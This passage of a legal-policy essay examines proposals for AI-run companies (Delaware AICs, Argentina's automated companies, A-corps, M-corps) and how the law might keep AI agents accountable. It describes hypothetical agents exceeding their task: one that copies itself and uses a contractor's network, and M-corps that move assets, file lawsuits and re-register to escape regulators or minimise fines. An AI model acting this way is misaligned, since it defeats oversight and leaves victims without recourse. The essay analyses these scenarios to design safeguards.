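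On October 26, 2026, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role in the plan. He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. But as of November 19 nobody had introduced it in the state's General Assembly, and that will probably not happen until 2027.

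The admissions committee would make it very hard to register 1,000 AICs overnight. If Delaware later let anyone form an AIC, that safeguard would disappear.

### Argentina's automated companies

On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would let AI agents run companies and make human shareholders optional. But *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous type would need humans in two roles: a legal representative to carry out any act that requires a person's signature, and a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. The bill was still a proposal in December.

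Holding promoters liable would discourage them from forming thousands of companies, at least if they had money to lose. It would be less useful against a company that behaved well at first and caused harm years later.

### The case for A-corps

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that companies could make AI agents easier to hold responsible. They imagine a man who lets an AI agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other developers. Months later the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use it.

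In such cases, Arbel and his co-authors want the law to identify the human being behind an agent's action, which they call "thin identity", and to determine where one AI agent ends and the next begins, which they call "thick identity". The law needs thick identity to influence an agent directly, because punishing one agent does not deter another with different goals.

The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It would have a secure digital certificate, and no act would count as the A-corp's without it. Investigators could use the certificate to identify the A-corp and its registered owners. A managing agent could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to a set amount.

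The A-corp would solve the problem of thick identity more gradually. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, which the A-corp would hold. A managing agent would therefore be careful to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps whose agents worked against each other would waste their resources and fail, so most of the survivors would behave like single agents with stable aims. These A-corps would then take care to avoid fines and damages.

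This is a clever use of corporate law, but it depends on the threat of losing assets. An AI system that can move its work to another company has less to lose than one whose resources are all in one place. Competition also eliminates companies that run out of money, which may not be the ones that break the law, since a company that cheats without getting caught would survive.

The A-corp's supporters accept that registration is essential. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog article, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, criticizes Argentina's bill for requiring little more than a declaration in the company's charter and the word "Automatizada" in its name. The bill would make a company pay for harm its agents cause, but a victim would first have to find out whose agents they were. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had warned that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to the financial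 and political system. The supporters reply that agents are entering that system anyway, and that registration at least attaches them to names and assets the law can reach.

### The case against M-corps

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre are much more pessimistic. Their December paper, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre 2026), calls companies without human control "machine corporations", or M-corps. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel 2026) explains that an AI system running a company would in practice gain the company's rights, including the right to spend money to influence elections. AI systems can also argue for further rights, and people sympathize with them more easily than with companies.

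Their most relevant scenario, which Markovic summarizes, begins with thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations, whose rules run as software on a blockchain. The M-corps do business in the United States and Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files lawsuits, moves assets to sister companies and registers new companies.

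In the scenario, dissolving an AI-run company may not be enough, because this does not switch off the software, which may already control other companies. Alexander and Simon considered such a company easy to stop because the state can dissolve it.

Hoel and Aguirre also argue that an M-corp has less reason to obey the law, because nobody can go to prison. Suppose a scheme would earn £50,000, with a 20 percent chance of a £500,000 fine. The expected fine is £100,000, so a company that could pay the full fine should drop the scheme. But if the company transfers its profits elsewhere every night and keeps only £1,000, it can lose no more than that to a fine, so the expected cost is £200.

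Human owners can also split a business into many companies with little money, but AI makes this cheaper. Claudio Zucca analyses how easily owners could do this in a paper that Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarizes. He finds that even groups of a few companies keep most of the benefit of limited liability.

Zucca adds that thousands of companies may use the same AI model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Rules modelled on insurance regulation would require enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. A shared failure with a yearly chance of 0.4 percent could fall outside that requirement, so reducing that chance to 0.1 percent would not lower the capital a company needs. He wants the law to combine the liability of companies under common control and to make developers pay for harm that defects in their models cause.

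Arbel and his co-authors agree with Hoel and Aguirre that the law should connect every AI agent to a human. They disagree about whether that human must control the company or only own it. There is little evidence either way, because no A-corp exists and the M-corps are hypothetical. Requiring control is safer for now, although it gives up some of the savings that make AI-run companies attractive.

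### Why bans on AI personality may miss

The Idaho and Utah laws that deny personhood to nature also deny it to AI, and Idaho's was the first in the country to do so. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states with such bans. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, interprets the Idaho and Utah laws as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood to animals, nature and AI. Both states still charter companies, but *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that the legislators behind the laws seem to have believed that only human beings should be legal persons.

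A ban of this kind stops a court from treating an AI system as a person. It may not affect an ordinary LLC managed by an AI system, because the legal person is the LLC. To cover such companies, a legislature would have to regulate who may control a company. It would also have to decide how to treat companies formed elsewhere, which courts normally recognize.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. The law would defeat an argument like Air Canada's, but it doesn't help a victim who can sue only a company with no assets.

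### Piercing the veil

Courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and whoever controls it, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), an English seller changed his mind about selling a house and transferred it to a company he had bought for the purpose. The judge ordered both the seller and the company to complete the sale. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption explained such cases by the narrow principle that a court may pierce the veil when someone deliberately evades an existing legal obligation by using a company he controls.

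This principle fits an agent that registers a company to evade its own rule, but it does not cover people who organize their affairs in advance to limit their liability. In New York's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting the fleet was not enough to make him personally liable.

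Veil piercing also comes after the harm, and it helps a victim only if the company has an owner with money. Bayern's memberless companies have no owner, so a victim would have to sue whoever set the company up or the developer of its software.

### Responsible humans and registries

Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human being with real control and responsibility, which would leave someone to question, sue or imprison. They acknowledge that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. This is an old problem. In 1998 an official review estimated that residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held some 15,000 directorships. It would help to limit how many companies one person may answer for and to make that person liable for harm they should have prevented.

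They also propose a national registry that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a car's number plate, linked to a human supervisor. The registry's reliability would depend on how well its operators check the entries. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, reports that eight people pleaded guilty in an $11 million scheme in which they altered or invented business records and then opened accounts in the payees' names at about 30 institutions. An AI agent could attempt the same fraud on a larger scale. American authorities also have less information about company owners than they otherwise would, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal duty to report their owners.

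These measures mainly help people find whoever is responsible for a company, but they do not stop new companies from gaining protection. Even if all 1,000 of the warehouse trader's companies were properly registered to him, an agent that counted legal persons would still flood the houses.

### Rules that look through entities

An agent's developer can deal with this directly by making the agent look through companies to the human beings behind them. The rule might read:

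> Do not create, merge, dissolve or use a legal entity to change whom these rules protect, or to do indirectly what the rules forbid you to do yourself. If you must compare how many are harmed, count human beings. Treat money or property taken from an entity as a loss to the people it serves, even if you cannot identify them.

In the flood, the agent would count 30 traders and 300 residents, regardless of what the trader had filed. It also could not empty the retired baker's company or use a second agent to pose as a hotel.

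The words "in order to" allow ordinary business. If the chain wants a separate company for each shop because its landlords prefer that, the agent may do the paperwork. To judge a doubtful request, the agent could ask whether the new company would still be useful if the agent had no rule against harm.

The people behind an entity can be hard to identify, because ownership may run through several countries and a charity has no owners. The last sentence of the rule therefore does not require the agent to name anyone. A company that has no members and serves nobody would get no protection from that sentence, which seems right, although its customers and creditors would usually have something to lose.

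### How exposed each view is

The view that "person" should keep its legal meaning is the most open to manipulation, because a company becomes a person as soon as the registrar accepts it and stops being one when it dissolves. A rule against such manipulation would help, but the agent would then have to judge why each company exists, which it cannot learn from a public register.

The view that organizations can be wronged in their own right seems safer because it excludes shell companies with no procedures for forming their own beliefs and aims, but AI weakens this defence. Someone could give each of the 1,000 companies a voting procedure and three AI directors with different instructions, so that the company sometimes reached conclusions most of its directors rejected. List considers group agents and AI systems similar phenomena, so it would be hard to exclude these companies only because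 their directors are software. A-corps would be even harder to exclude, since their supporters expect them to become agents with stable goals.

A supporter of this view could reply that companies with trivial or artificial aims deserve little weight, or that an organization must contain human beings to count. The second reply is simple, but it brings the view closer to the position that only human beings matter.

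Most of these tricks fail against a list of protected interests. Stealing the warehouse trader's stock is theft whether it belongs to one company or 1,000. The list is weaker where it depends on ownership. If an agent persuades a firm to transfer its property to a company the agent controls, the agent might claim that the property no longer "belongs to someone else". The ban on using falsehoods would prohibit this only if the agent had lied.

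The view that only human beings are protected in their own right is the hardest to get around by creating or using legal entities, because a legal filing cannot create or remove a human being. This holds only if the agent traces companies' losses to the people who bear them.
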